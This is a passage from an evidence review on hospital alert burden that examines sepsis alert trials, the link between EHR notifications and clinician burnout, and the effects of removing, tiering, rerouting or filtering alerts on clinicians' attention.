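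They also had more room to improve. MetroHealth had been missing its one-hour target for antibiotics and had no standard team response to sepsis. In San Diego, the improvement in survival was at the safety-net hospital. Stanford and the Colorado children's hospitals, by contrast, had already spent years improving sepsis care before their trials. This pattern comes from a handful of hospitals, and researchers noticed it after seeing the results, so it is only a reasonable guess about where alerts will work.

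Giving someone clear responsibility for the response seems to be necessary, or at least very useful. MetroHealth relied on pharmacists, San Diego relied on nurses, and the Saudi wards had a procedure that both nurse and physician had to document. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* supports this with evidence from a hospital where a high score on a different alert, for general deterioration, triggered a meeting between nurse and physician. Patients who scored just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care than those just below it, though the two groups should otherwise have been very similar. But Stanford also had a dedicated nurse and a bedside protocol, and its alert had no measurable effect, probably because the doctors already knew which patients were at risk.

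Sepsis warnings don't appear to need a sophisticated model to help patients. The two largest trials with favourable results for patients used qSOFA, which a nurse can work out in a minute, and ESM v1. Accuracy still matters, because a hospital can't send a pharmacist to every false alarm. None of these studies tested ESM v2, so hospitals switching to it have good evidence that it ranks patients better but don't yet know whether their patients will do better.

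## Does alert burden burn clinicians out?

Clinicians who feel overwhelmed by alerts report more burnout, but there is little evidence that the number of alerts causes it. Most of the research is about inbox notifications, not pop-ups or sepsis alerts. Two PubMed searches found no study that compared clinicians' burnout with the number of pop-ups or sepsis alerts they received, though a wider search might find one.

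Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after prolonged stress at work, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. It differs from alert fatigue, since a doctor can click through useless pop-ups all day and still enjoy the job, or read every alert carefully and be worn out.

### Pop-ups and sepsis alerts

The closest thing to evidence on pop-ups comes from a children's hospital system in Texas. Sanghavi, Ngai and Bernard, in *Promoting Wellbeing by Creating Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, report that 63% of physicians surveyed there had moderate to severe burnout, and that the system was among the children's hospitals with the most medication pop-ups. They argue that pop-ups worsen burnout by adding to physicians' mental load. They may be right, but figures from one hospital system can't establish this, and its inbox messages had also risen from 10,000 to 30,000 a year over three years.

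Staff dislike poor sepsis alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many doctors in training find them disruptive and unhelpful, and nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its Epic alerts during the pandemic. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted alerts and did not measure burnout, which is much more serious than a few weeks of annoyance.

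Pop-ups also get little attention in reviews of burnout and the EHR. *Electronic Health Record Burnout in Surgery and Strategies to Improve Burnout* grouped the contributors to burnout reported in 25 studies, and pop-ups had no category of their own. Seventeen studies reported time demands, 15 documentation, eight messaging and four poor usability.

Pop-ups may matter less than inboxes because they take so little time. Khan and Schnipper cite an estimate that 53,106 hospital pop-ups a month, evidently Duke's, took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. At that rate, even the busiest 5% of Duke's clinicians would average less than 15 minutes a month on them. By contrast, the primary care physicians in *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* (Akbar, Mark and colleagues, 2021) spent an average of 65 minutes on their inboxes every workday. However,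 the Duke count leaves out drug-interaction warnings, and a doctor who forgets what they were about to order because of a pop-up loses more than five seconds.

Clinicians can also ignore a pop-up more easily than a test result. One of the Australian junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed felt no fatigue from alerts because they were so ineffective that the doctors didn't rely on them. But a doctor who finds an abnormal potassium result in the inbox may have to phone the patient, change a prescription and order another test. Findings about inboxes may therefore overstate the effect of pop-ups on clinicians.

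### Physicians with more messages

The best-known evidence for a link comes from the Palo Alto Medical Foundation in California. Tai-Seale, Dillon and colleagues (2019), in *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms*, found that the average physician there received 243 inbox messages a week. The EHR generated 114, compared with 53 from colleagues and 30 from patients. In a survey, 36% of the physicians reported burnout symptoms. Those who received more system-generated messages than average had a 40% higher probability of burnout.

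That is a relative increase. If half the physicians were above the average and half below, the burnout rates would be roughly 42% in the first group and 30% in the second.

Many system-generated messages convey information and also create work. Suppose the hip patient has gone home, and software detects that she has never had a bone density scan. Her family doctor gets an automated reminder and has to check the record, order the scan and contact her. In *EHR messaging improvements could be key to reducing physician burnout*, Miliard quotes the researchers as saying that physicians who lose control over their schedules in this way may be left "feeling defeated". The researchers accepted that some of these reminders improve care for patients with chronic illnesses, but questioned whether frontline physicians should receive them all.

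The message counts came from the EHR, so physicians' moods could not have distorted them. But physicians who receive more messages also differ in other ways, including specialty. Miliard reports that family physicians and internists received more than two and a half times as many system-generated messages as surgeons. Burnout is more common in primary care than in other specialties, and messages are only one possible reason. Physicians who thought well of their work environment had lower odds of burnout, which could mean that a good workplace protects against burnout or that burned-out physicians judge their workplace more harshly.

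### Feeling overloaded and being busy

Gregory, Russo and Singh (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout*, tried to separate how overloaded clinicians felt from how long they spent on alerts. They surveyed 16 primary care clinicians at a large veterans' hospital in the southern United States. The clinicians rated their agreement with statements such as "The number of alerts exceeds what I can effectively manage" (perceived load) and reported how many hours a day they spent on alerts (actual load). The average was more than two hours. Nine more questions covered three dimensions of burnout (physical fatigue, cognitive weariness and emotional exhaustion).

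Clinicians who felt more overloaded had more physical fatigue and cognitive weariness. The relationship with emotional exhaustion was weaker and could have been due to chance. The hours clinicians spent on alerts did not predict any of the three, and correlated only weakly with how overloaded they felt (r = 0.24).

With only 16 people, this result can't establish much. In a sample that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of hours. Clinicians who spent longer on alerts did tend to report somewhat more physical fatigue. The correlation between hours and perceived load is just as uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated from the sample size) from about −0.3 to 0.7. Gregory and colleagues call hours "objective" workload, but the clinicians estimated their own hours, and a doctor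 who answers messages between patients may have little idea how much time they take in a day.

In discussions, many of the same clinicians were frustrated that their schedules didn't include enough protected time for alerts, meaning inbox hours with no patients booked. The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted fewer alerts. Some had already turned off the optional ones, while others wanted to see every alert because they feared missing something or distrusted the software's ranges for abnormal test results.

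### Nurses and bedside alarms

The largest correlation between alarm fatigue and burnout comes from intensive care nurses. In *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, Wang, Chai and Fan (2026) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.75), which would mean that differences in alarm fatigue account for about 30% of the variation in burnout.

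The review covers 31 studies and 8,219 nurses, but only two of the studies, with 587 nurses in total, measured alarm fatigue. Their results differed considerably (I² of 95%). The pooled figures imply a correlation between alarm fatigue and burnout of about 0.4 in one study and about 0.65 in the other. One of the two also measured general workload, which correlated with burnout at 0.74. Nurses who report alarm fatigue may simply have too much work, of which alarms are only a part.

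A month later, *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reported a much weaker correlation of 0.17 among 219 intensive care nurses at four Iranian hospitals. This means alarm fatigue accounts for about 3% of the variation in burnout. More than half of the nurses had no alarm fatigue by the study's scale and none scored in the highest band, which may have left too little variation for a strong correlation to appear. The burnout scores also look odd. About 96% of the nurses fell into the worst category for personal accomplishment. Their answers to the questions about detachment from patients were not very consistent with one another, and noisy measurements tend to weaken a correlation.

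Both papers concern bedside alarms, so even a firm correlation of 0.55 would say little about a doctor's inbox or an EHR pop-up.

### When the Veterans Health Administration cut notifications

All the studies above compared people at one point in time. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, offers a better test because it surveyed its staff before and after changing the number of notifications.

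In an earlier survey, 87% of primary care clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had called the number of notifications unmanageable. In 2017, the VHA had each facility set a list of mandatory notifications and train clinicians to turn off optional ones they didn't need. Some facilities cut notifications by more than half, while others ended up with more, possibly because they had already trimmed their lists and had to add mandatory items back.

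O'Connor, Helfrich and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout*, used this variation as a natural experiment, a study of a change that the researchers did not arrange. They matched notification counts at 138 facilities with survey answers from 6,459 primary care clinicians in 2016 and 2018. A clinician counted as burned out if they felt burned out, or worried that the job was hardening them emotionally, at least once a week. The last column below shows how burnout changed compared with facilities where notifications stayed about the same, adjusted for clinicians' age, sex and years at the VHA.

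| Change in notifications | Facilities | Per clinician per day, 2016 and 2018 | Difference in burnout, percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 30% | 20 | 159; 83 | +3.6 (−5.7 to 12.9) |
| Fell by 7–30% | 51 | 132; 111 | +1.1 (−4.5 to 6.9) |
| Changed by less than 7% | 41 | 123; 122 | – |
| Rose by 7–30% | 19 | 113; 130 | −0.4 (−10.2 to 9.4) |
| Rose by more than 30% | 7 | 83; 142 | −7.2 (−16.8 to 2.4) |

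None of the differences is statistically significant. Burnout fell most at the seven facilities where notifications rose most, the opposite of what we would expect if notifications caused burnout. Those facilities started with unusually high burnout, at 61%, and averaged only about 20 respondents each, so the fall probably reflects chance more than any benefit of extra messages.

Burnout fell across the VHA during these two years. At facilities where notifications hardly changed, it fell from 51% to 44%. A hospital that cut its notifications in 2017 and looked only at its own surveys would have seen burnout drop and might well have credited the cut.

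The study can't rule out a modest benefit. At the facilities with the largest cuts, the interval includes a fall in burnout nearly 6 percentage points greater than elsewhere, which would be worthwhile. It excludes an improvement as large as the 12-point gap implied by the Palo Alto figures, even though these facilities had roughly halved their notifications. The comparison is loose, because the Palo Alto gap is between physicians above and below an average and concerns only system-generated messages.

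The study might also have missed a real effect. The VHA counted notifications for only some clinicians at each facility, and the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match a clinician's burnout to that clinician's inbox. If the clinicians in the first count had unusually full inboxes, the facility would appear to improve at the second count even if nothing had changed. The facilities with the largest falls started with the highest counts, and those with the largest rises started with the lowest, as one would expect if some of the change were noise. Any benefit could also have faded by spring 2018, when the VHA ran the second survey.

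Still, this is the strongest evidence on whether fewer notifications mean less burnout, because it compares each facility with itself over time. A facility's location, management style or patients can't explain the result unless they changed at the same time as the notifications.

### Counts that predict little

Baxter, Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout*, found no clear relationship either. They examined 1.45 million messages that 609 physicians at the University of California San Diego had received in the year before a survey, and used software to score each message as positive, neutral or negative. Half the physicians reported burnout. They had received an average of 2,501 messages, compared with 2,270 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' messages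 were about equally long, and about 5% were negative in each group.

This seems to contradict the Palo Alto study, which Ming Tai-Seale also worked on. But the San Diego physicians averaged about 46 messages a week, less than a fifth of the Palo Alto figure. The sample included anaesthetists, radiologists and emergency physicians as well as family doctors, and message counts varied widely between physicians. Baxter and colleagues' confidence interval is consistent with burned-out physicians having received up to 735 more messages a year than the others, or about 30% of the average. They analysed all messages together and patients' messages separately, but did not separately analyse the system-generated messages that had mattered in Palo Alto.

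The finding about tone also needs careful interpretation. Some patients sent abusive messages, including one that wished the physician an eternity in hell. The physician might remember a message like that for months, but it would barely change an average score across thousands of messages.

Other characteristics predicted burnout better than messages did. After adjustment, women had 60% higher odds of burnout than men, and physicians with more than 15 years in practice had less than half the odds of those with fewer.

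*Predicting Primary Care Physician Burnout From Electronic Health Record Use Measures* (2024) tested whether a health system could identify burned-out physicians from its EHR logs instead of surveying them. It combined measures of workload and efficiency with 396 surveys from 233 physicians. The main model's AUROC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.77), little better than chance. The most informative variables included the physician's age and how much of each note other team members had written.

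A cause of burnout can be nearly useless for predicting which individuals burn out, so poor prediction doesn't mean that workload is harmless. Suppose the Palo Alto association were entirely causal, so that receiving more messages than average raised a physician's risk of burnout from 30% to 42%. Knowing whether a physician received more messages than average would still give an AUROC of only about 0.57, because many physicians with few messages are burned out and many with full inboxes are not.

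Predictions from the logs were somewhat more accurate for whole clinics, identifying the quarter with the most burnout with 56% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Among 60 clinics, they would correctly flag about eight of the 15 worst and wrongly flag about seven others. This might be accurate enough to decide where to ask people how they are doing.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the evidence linking alert burden to burnout comes from measuring both with the same questionnaire, so anything that biases one answer is likely to bias the other. A doctor who responds after a bad night on call may report both unmanageable alerts and feeling drained, however many alerts arrived that week. The questions can also overlap. Part of the alarm fatigue scale in the Iranian study covers psychosomatic symptoms, which a burned-out nurse might have even on a quiet ward.

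Burnout can also make the same number of notifications feel more burdensome. If two doctors each get 120 a day and one is burned out, that doctor will probably be more likely to call the number unmanageable. In that case, burnout causes at least part of the perceived burden, and cutting notifications would do little for the burnout. The surveys taken at a single time cannot show which came first.

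Neither explanation works for the Palo Alto study, which took its counts from the EHR. Its result may differ because physicians had to act on the automated reminders, so each one could take much longer than the messages the VHA removed. The VHA concentrated on removing duplicates and notices that clinicians only had to read, such as word that a patient had missed an appointment. O'Connor and colleagues point out that clinicians may have spent little time on these or already ignored them. For a hypothetical doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on 128 notifications, removing 40 that take three seconds each would cut the count by nearly a third but save only two minutes.

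Message counts also don't show whether a message was useful. *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* reports interviews with physicians about the predictors a burnout model had identified. One physician described getting a notice whenever a patient went to the emergency room or saw another doctor. The physician found some of these notices very useful and wanted them immediately, but considered others unnecessary. The EHR may file both under the same label, so a hospital that cut this type of message would lose the useful notices along with the unnecessary ones.

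### When the work gets done

How inbox work fits into a physician's day may matter more than the number of messages. Akbar and colleagues had 47 primary care physicians in northern California wear wrist sensors for a week. The sensors estimated stress from heart rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats, which shrink under stress. EHR logs recorded when each physician worked on the inbox. The study measured a week of stress rather than burnout, but it didn't rely on physicians to rate both their workload and their feelings.

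Ten of the physicians did most of their inbox work in the early morning or evening, 17 did nearly all of it during working hours, and 20 often stayed late at the office to finish. The three groups spent about the same total time on their inboxes, but those who did most of their inbox work outside working hours were under stress for 33% of the measured time at work, compared with 18% for those who kept to working hours and 22% for those who stayed late.

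One physician in the evening group described giving up sleep to get more done at home, then being too tired to work efficiently the next day. That would explain why evening inbox work is associated with daytime stress. Alternatively, hectic clinics may both cause the stress and leave physicians no time for the inbox until the evening. The group had only ten people, so a few unusual individuals could also produce the difference.

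Akbar and colleagues also looked at each physician day by day. Stress was higher on days with more inbox work and more switching between EHR windows, while other EHR work was associated with slightly less stress. Together, the measured factors explained about 15% of the variation in stress, and lasting differences between individuals explained most of the rest. The analysis treated each stressed minute as a separate event, but such minutes tend to come in runs, so the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

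The physicians rated their own stress on their phones three times a day, and the ratings did not differ between the three groups. When asked for a general view, they attributed 60% of their work-related distress to the inbox, again with no significant difference between groups. Akbar and colleagues note that people's reports often don't match what sensors record. Relying on either alone is risky because a survey could miss physical signs of strain, and sensor data don't show whether the strain bothers the physician.

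These results make protected time a plausible remedy. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of clinicians said they stayed late or came in at weekends to answer alerts, and one of their participants considered the lack of time to deal with alerts a bigger problem than the number of them. *Surprisingly Helpful* describes a primary care practice that introduced scheduled slots for this work. But neither Gregory and colleagues nor Akbar and colleagues tested whether protected time lowers burnout. Protected time for the inbox also leaves doctors with less time to see patients, so fewer patients are seen unless the hospital hires someone else to see them.

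### Cutting hours and leaving

In a Palo Alto survey, 29% of physicians planned to reduce their clinical work in the coming year. Those who received more system-generated messages than average were 38% more likely to plan this, which would mean roughly 34% compared with 24% if half of the physicians were above average. The survey measured intentions, and many people who plan to cut their hours don't.

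At the practice that introduced the inbox slots, some doctors had already gone part-time, taking a substantial pay cut, to make the workload manageable. Before the pandemic, the practice's doctors estimated that they spent an average of 20 hours a week on 390 inbox tasks, about three minutes each, and most of that time was unpaid. Those who went part-time saw fewer patients so that they could keep up with the inbox, and a count of resignations would not include them.

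Across four studies of Chinese intensive care nurses, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between burnout and the intention to quit, though the results varied widely. Their pooled analysis did not include the relationship between alarm fatigue and the intention to quit. Gregory and colleagues put the cost of replacing a physician who leaves at $250,000 or more.

There is little data on clinicians who actually left, but it suggests that the value of alerts matters more than their number. In 2010, primary care turnover was slightly lower at VHA facilities where clinicians thought inbox alerts helped them do their jobs well. The alerts may not be the reason, since clinicians at a well-run facility might both stay longer and think better of its software. Clinicians were also more inclined to quit where the VHA monitored how they handled alerts and gave them feedback, so closer monitoring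 may not be a good way for hospitals to solve the problem.

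## Does cutting or redesigning alerts restore attention?

Hospitals have removed large numbers of alerts without obvious harm, but there is little evidence that clinicians then pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Acceptance rates often rise after a cut, partly because the alerts that clinicians always ignored are no longer counted. At the hospital that tested most directly whether attention improves, doctors responded no better to the alerts it had not changed.

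### Switching alerts off

The simplest remedy is to turn off alerts that clinicians don't need. Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two pop-ups that together appeared about 13,000 times a month (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*). One notified doctors that a drug was "powerful" but required no action. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less because the prescription contained seven or more drugs, under a government rule meant to discourage overprescribing.

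The researchers compared prescriptions in the year before the change with those in the year after. The share that included powerful drugs did not jump when the alert disappeared, and then declined slightly. The share with seven or more drugs immediately rose by about half a percentage point and stayed there, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.0096). This result is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says that the cut did not significantly alter prescribing.

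Takizawa and colleagues suggest that Covid-19 may explain part of the rise, since the pandemic disrupted care in the region during the first year. The alert may also have been persuading a few doctors to shorten their prescriptions, even though doctors ranked it the second most problematic of the hospital's alerts. The hospital observed no patient harm from the change, and its alert team recommended sending the information in periodic reports instead.

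Turning off a whole category of alerts can also remove useful warnings. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) cites research on drugs that lengthen the QT interval, such as citalopram and ondansetron. In that research, limiting alerts to the most obviously risky drugs would not have made them more accurate, and would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

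### Committees that cut and committees that don't

A hospital group in Singapore made much deeper cuts. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a committee of doctors, pharmacists and informatics staff that began work in 2019. The committee chose which alerts to target using data on how often each one fired and how often clinicians overrode it. It then asked users for informal feedback and negotiated changes with the specialists concerned. The committee had no junior doctors, who write most of the orders, because their postings were too short.

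The committee changed seven alerts. It removed one that asked staff to record that each new patient should be resuscitated if necessary, because the hospital could assume this unless someone documented otherwise. It also removed a reminder to take out or justify a urinary catheter after three days, because infection specialists thought teaching staff would work better.

Four of the seven alerts asked staff to review a patient's allergies. They appeared when anyone opened the ordering screen, even just to look, and they went to nurses who had no authority to verify the allergy list. The committee restricted the alerts to people who were ordering a drug and could act on the warning. It also discovered that the software had excluded dentists, who needed the alerts.

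Pop-ups fell by 60%, from about 297,000 a month in 2018 to 120,000 in 2021, even though the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360. The committee also reviewed new alerts, each of which needed a clinician responsible for it and a plan for checking whether it worked.

The hospitals recorded no serious safety events linked to the changes. In the two places where they already counted catheter infections, the rate per 1,000 catheter days rose between 2018 and 2021, from 3.39 to 4.26 in intensive care and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. These increases could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out that removing the catheter reminder contributed to them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not review patients' notes for less serious harm.

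Ng and colleagues estimate that the cut saved 3,600 hours of staff time a year, assuming that each removed alert would have taken 6.1 seconds. That was the average for alerts after the cut, and clinicians probably dismissed the useless ones faster. At 1.4 seconds each, in line with another study they cite, the saving would be about 830 hours.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has found it much harder to remove alerts. Khan and Schnipper report that its information systems team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. The team takes some of these alerts back to the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to remove them. The hospital retires zero to two alerts a month from a pool of thousands, and even at two a month, retiring 2,000 would take more than 80 years.

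The committees worry more about missing a warning than about showing too many. This is understandable, because after a patient is harmed, investigators can identify an alert that someone switched off but are unlikely to trace the harm to hundreds of earlier, useless pop-ups. Unlike the clinicians who receive the alerts, the hospital's administration considers an alert successful if it fires as designed. One member of the information systems team described a 20% acceptance rate as really good.

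Alerts are also a cheap response to problems that need more staff. Khan and Schnipper give the example of incomplete lists of patients' home medicines. A hospital could hire and train pharmacy technicians to complete them, but it is easier to add a pop-up telling the doctor that the list is incomplete. Removing that pop-up would still leave the lists incomplete.

### Repairing alerts that misfire

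Some alerts concern a real danger but appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. Hospitals can find many of these by starting with the alerts that clinicians override most. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined about 1,500 types of pop-up alert at Mayo Clinic, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

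The team plotted overrides over time and showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff. One alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. The panel noted that the alert was based on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, not on the reason for admission, and that nurses could not act on it from within the alert. Repairing an alert like this makes more sense than removing it.

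Another alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Clinicians began overriding it much more often in April 2023, and the panel didn't know why. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews revealed that the alert had originally helped infection control staff survey patients, but the hospital had later changed it to interrupt bedside nurses and other clinicians. The nurses felt this surveillance was not their job. The spike came when Mayo ended universal masking, which the alert's designers could hardly have foreseen.

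The team recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without a pop-up. This should reduce interruptions for nurses, but the study gives no figures on whether isolation improved. Repairing alerts can also reduce their number only so far, because about half of Mayo's interruptions related to regulation or compliance. A hospital may have to keep such alerts even if clinicians find them useless.

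In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee launched Clickbusters, a programme that asked clinicians to do much of the work of fixing alerts themselves. Vanderbilt's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes it as a grassroots effort. Participants took on individual alerts, followed a ten-step process and competed in a game-like format. According to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022), they checked why an alert fired, read the comments clinicians had left when overriding it, and emailed the people who received it most often. They then reviewed the medical evidence, agreed on changes with the departments affected, and tested the new version.

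To help participants choose, Vanderbilt gave each group of related alerts a burden score, equal to the total number of firings plus ten times the number of overridden pop-ups. In the period it measured, flu vaccine alerts fired 39,740 times and clinicians overrode 6,681 pop-ups, for a score of 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis in children scored 4,398. The formula gives priority to alerts with many overridden pop-ups, but it leaves out how much harm a missed warning could cause.

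In two three-month rounds, participants reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts and reduced weekly firings by more than 70,000, or 15%. Only about 9% of the original 488,425 weekly firings were interruptive, so we can't tell from the 15% reduction how many fewer pop-ups clinicians saw. The programme is still useful evidence that clinicians will help fix alerts if a hospital gives them the tools and the authority.

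### Making serious alerts stand out

Tiering means presenting alerts differently depending on their severity. A hospital might use red for a dangerous drug interaction and yellow for a minor one, or let only the dangerous one interrupt the clinician. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which tiering interaction alerts led clinicians to accept more of the severe and moderate ones.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 papers on drug alerts published between 2007 and 2017. Common designs included tiered alerts, buttons for quick corrections such as lowering a dose, and a requirement to give a reason for overriding. None clearly increased acceptance. The reviewers excluded hard stops because they wanted to study how prescribers respond when free to refuse.

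Researchers measure acceptance of alerts in two ways. Some count only what the prescriber clicks in the pop-up. Others also search the patient's chart for later changes, such as a lower dose ordered an hour after the prescriber dismissed the warning. In three studies that used both methods, including later changes raised the acceptance rate from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66%, and from 18% to 47%. The second method can count changes the prescriber would have made without the alert. Comparing a rate from one method with a rate from the other could make a redesign look twice as good, or half as good, as it is.

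Tiered alerts also depend on the quality of their severity ratings. Hospitals often buy these ratings from a drug database company, and clinicians may disagree with them. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites a study that found no correlation between an alert's rated severity and how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off.

Passive alerts are easier to overlook, as the Australian junior doctors reported, so the Singapore committee's allergy alerts combined a passive reminder with a pop-up. The reminder appeared in the part of the record where doctors were supposed to review allergies. The pop-up appeared later only if they had not done so, which meant it never interrupted doctors who followed the usual steps.

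### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain and colleagues found that prescribers accepted more advice when alerts did not interrupt them. Among the 22 studies that searched charts for changes, prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice they received in other ways. Four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could contact the prescriber. Two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers start the check themselves.

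Pharmacists have advantages over pop-ups because they can discard irrelevant alerts, explain the others and suggest another drug. Hussain and colleagues also point out that a polite coworker is easier to listen to than a warning in large red capitals. If the hip patient's doctor orders a dose too high for her kidneys, a pharmacist can check her latest creatinine and call the doctor to suggest a specific dose.

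The difference between 39% and 62% probably exaggerates the benefit, though. The pharmacist alerts covered areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, where prescribers may be more willing to take advice, and the figures come from different studies in different hospitals. Filtering can also raise the acceptance rate by leaving discarded alerts out of the calculation. If a pharmacist receives 100 alerts, discards 70 and calls the prescriber about the other 30, and the prescriber accepts 20, the acceptance rate is 67% of the calls but 20% of the alerts.

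Rerouting also means that the pharmacist has to read the 70 useless alerts. Pharmacists can become fatigued too, and a warning may arrive too late if the pharmacy is busy or closed. Rerouting therefore suits problems that can wait an hour better than it suits a drug that a nurse is about to inject.

### Using what the record already contains

Contextual filtering uses patient data to decide whether to show an alert. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* gives the example of an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, prescribed with a potassium supplement, which together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The software can look up the patient's last potassium result and make the warning stronger or weaker accordingly.

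A normal potassium result doesn't mean the combination is safe, because the patient's potassium may rise after they start taking both drugs. A sensible rule would also consider how old the result is and whether the doctor has ordered another test. The software could suppress the alert just as the patient's condition changes, which is also a risk of silencing sepsis scores.

The Alabama researchers proposed using a patient's history in the same way, by suppressing allergy alerts for drugs the patient had already received, but they did not test this on live alerts. Clinicians in Boston also wanted the software to consider their reasoning. Some had written to the pharmacy to explain why they were giving a drug despite a recorded allergy, and still got the alert.

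Filtering is the most direct remedy for clinicians' reasoned disregard of alerts, but it depends on accurate records and takes time to build and maintain. Hussain and colleagues say that attempts to refine alert rules have had mixed results, and that hospitals often find it hard to justify disabling alerts because of safety concerns or pressure from patient safety groups.

### Did attention recover?

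Acceptance rates can rise after a hospital cuts alerts even if clinicians behave as before. Suppose clinicians receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are useful, and accept 10 of the useful ones and none of the others. Their acceptance rate is 10%. If the hospital removes 60 useless alerts and the clinicians still accept the same 10, the rate rises to 25%. Attention has recovered only if they start accepting more of the 20 useful alerts.

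Nurses at a hospital in Singapore received the seven targeted alerts about 69,000 times a month before the changes and acted on almost none. Afterwards, they received them 183 times a month and acted on 98%. The rate rose because the hospital had stopped sending nurses alerts they had no authority to resolve, not because the nurses had become more attentive.

Ng and colleagues report that the share of pop-ups that led to action across all staff in Singapore rose from 8% to 55%, but the 8% is inconsistent with the study's other figures. They also report that before the changes, staff acted on 33% of pop-ups from the seven targeted alerts. That would be about 79,000 actions a month, while 8% of all pop-ups is only about 24,000. If the 33% is correct, the overall rate was at least 26% before the changes, so it roughly doubled at most.

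Ng and colleagues say that staff also responded more often to alerts outside the seven, which would be better evidence that attention recovered. But by 2021 those alerts included more than 300 that had not existed in 2018. The committee had screened new alerts for usefulness, so staff may have responded more because the alerts were better. The researchers did not check whether staff followed through on what they clicked.

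The clearest test comes from Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, which stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014 and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians withdrew rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

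Clinicians withdrew a larger share of the orders that triggered alerts, but far fewer orders triggered them, so the number withdrawn fell from about 3,300 to 2,900 (calculated from the study's figures). The hospital could not tell whether clinicians later placed the same orders again.

The study also looked separately at orders that set off only one alert, which makes it possible to compare types.

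| Type of alert | Alerts before; after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217; 4,461 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544; 23,290 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274; 2,199 | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Earlier adverse reaction | 104; 208 | 22.1% | 26.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but a change in which alerts were counted could explain the entire increase. The earlier rate combined severe and intermediate alerts, which the hospital could not separate, while the later rate covered only severe ones. The figures would be the same if clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones.

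The duplicate and allergy alerts are more informative because the hospital did not change them. If fewer interruptions had restored attention, clinicians should have accepted more of both. Instead, acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The small rise in acceptance of adverse reaction alerts could easily be due to chance.

This comparison is imperfect because some of the later duplicate alerts would previously have appeared alongside an intermediate interaction alert, and so would not have counted as single alerts. These made up perhaps a fifth of the later group. But even if clinicians accepted only 4% of them, excluding them would raise the later acceptance rate only from 7.7% to about 8.7%.

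The UCLA study linked physicians' responses to the previous 90 days of reminders, so five months should have been long enough to see some change. The Baltimore result more likely occurred because the remaining alerts were still poor. The duplicate alert fired for any drug the patient had received in the last 24 hours, including drugs that doctors routinely reorder more than once a day, so clinicians who had learned to ignore it had no reason to stop. All the alerts also appeared in the same box, font and colour, which made a severe interaction look the same as a routine duplicate.

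This result fits reasoned disregard better than overload, but it comes from one hospital, where one in six drug orders still set off an alert. A deeper cut, or one that left only accurate alerts, might work better. The study did not measure patient harm. In Japan, Takizawa and colleagues could not test whether attention recovered, because the hospital's software did not record how doctors responded to alerts.

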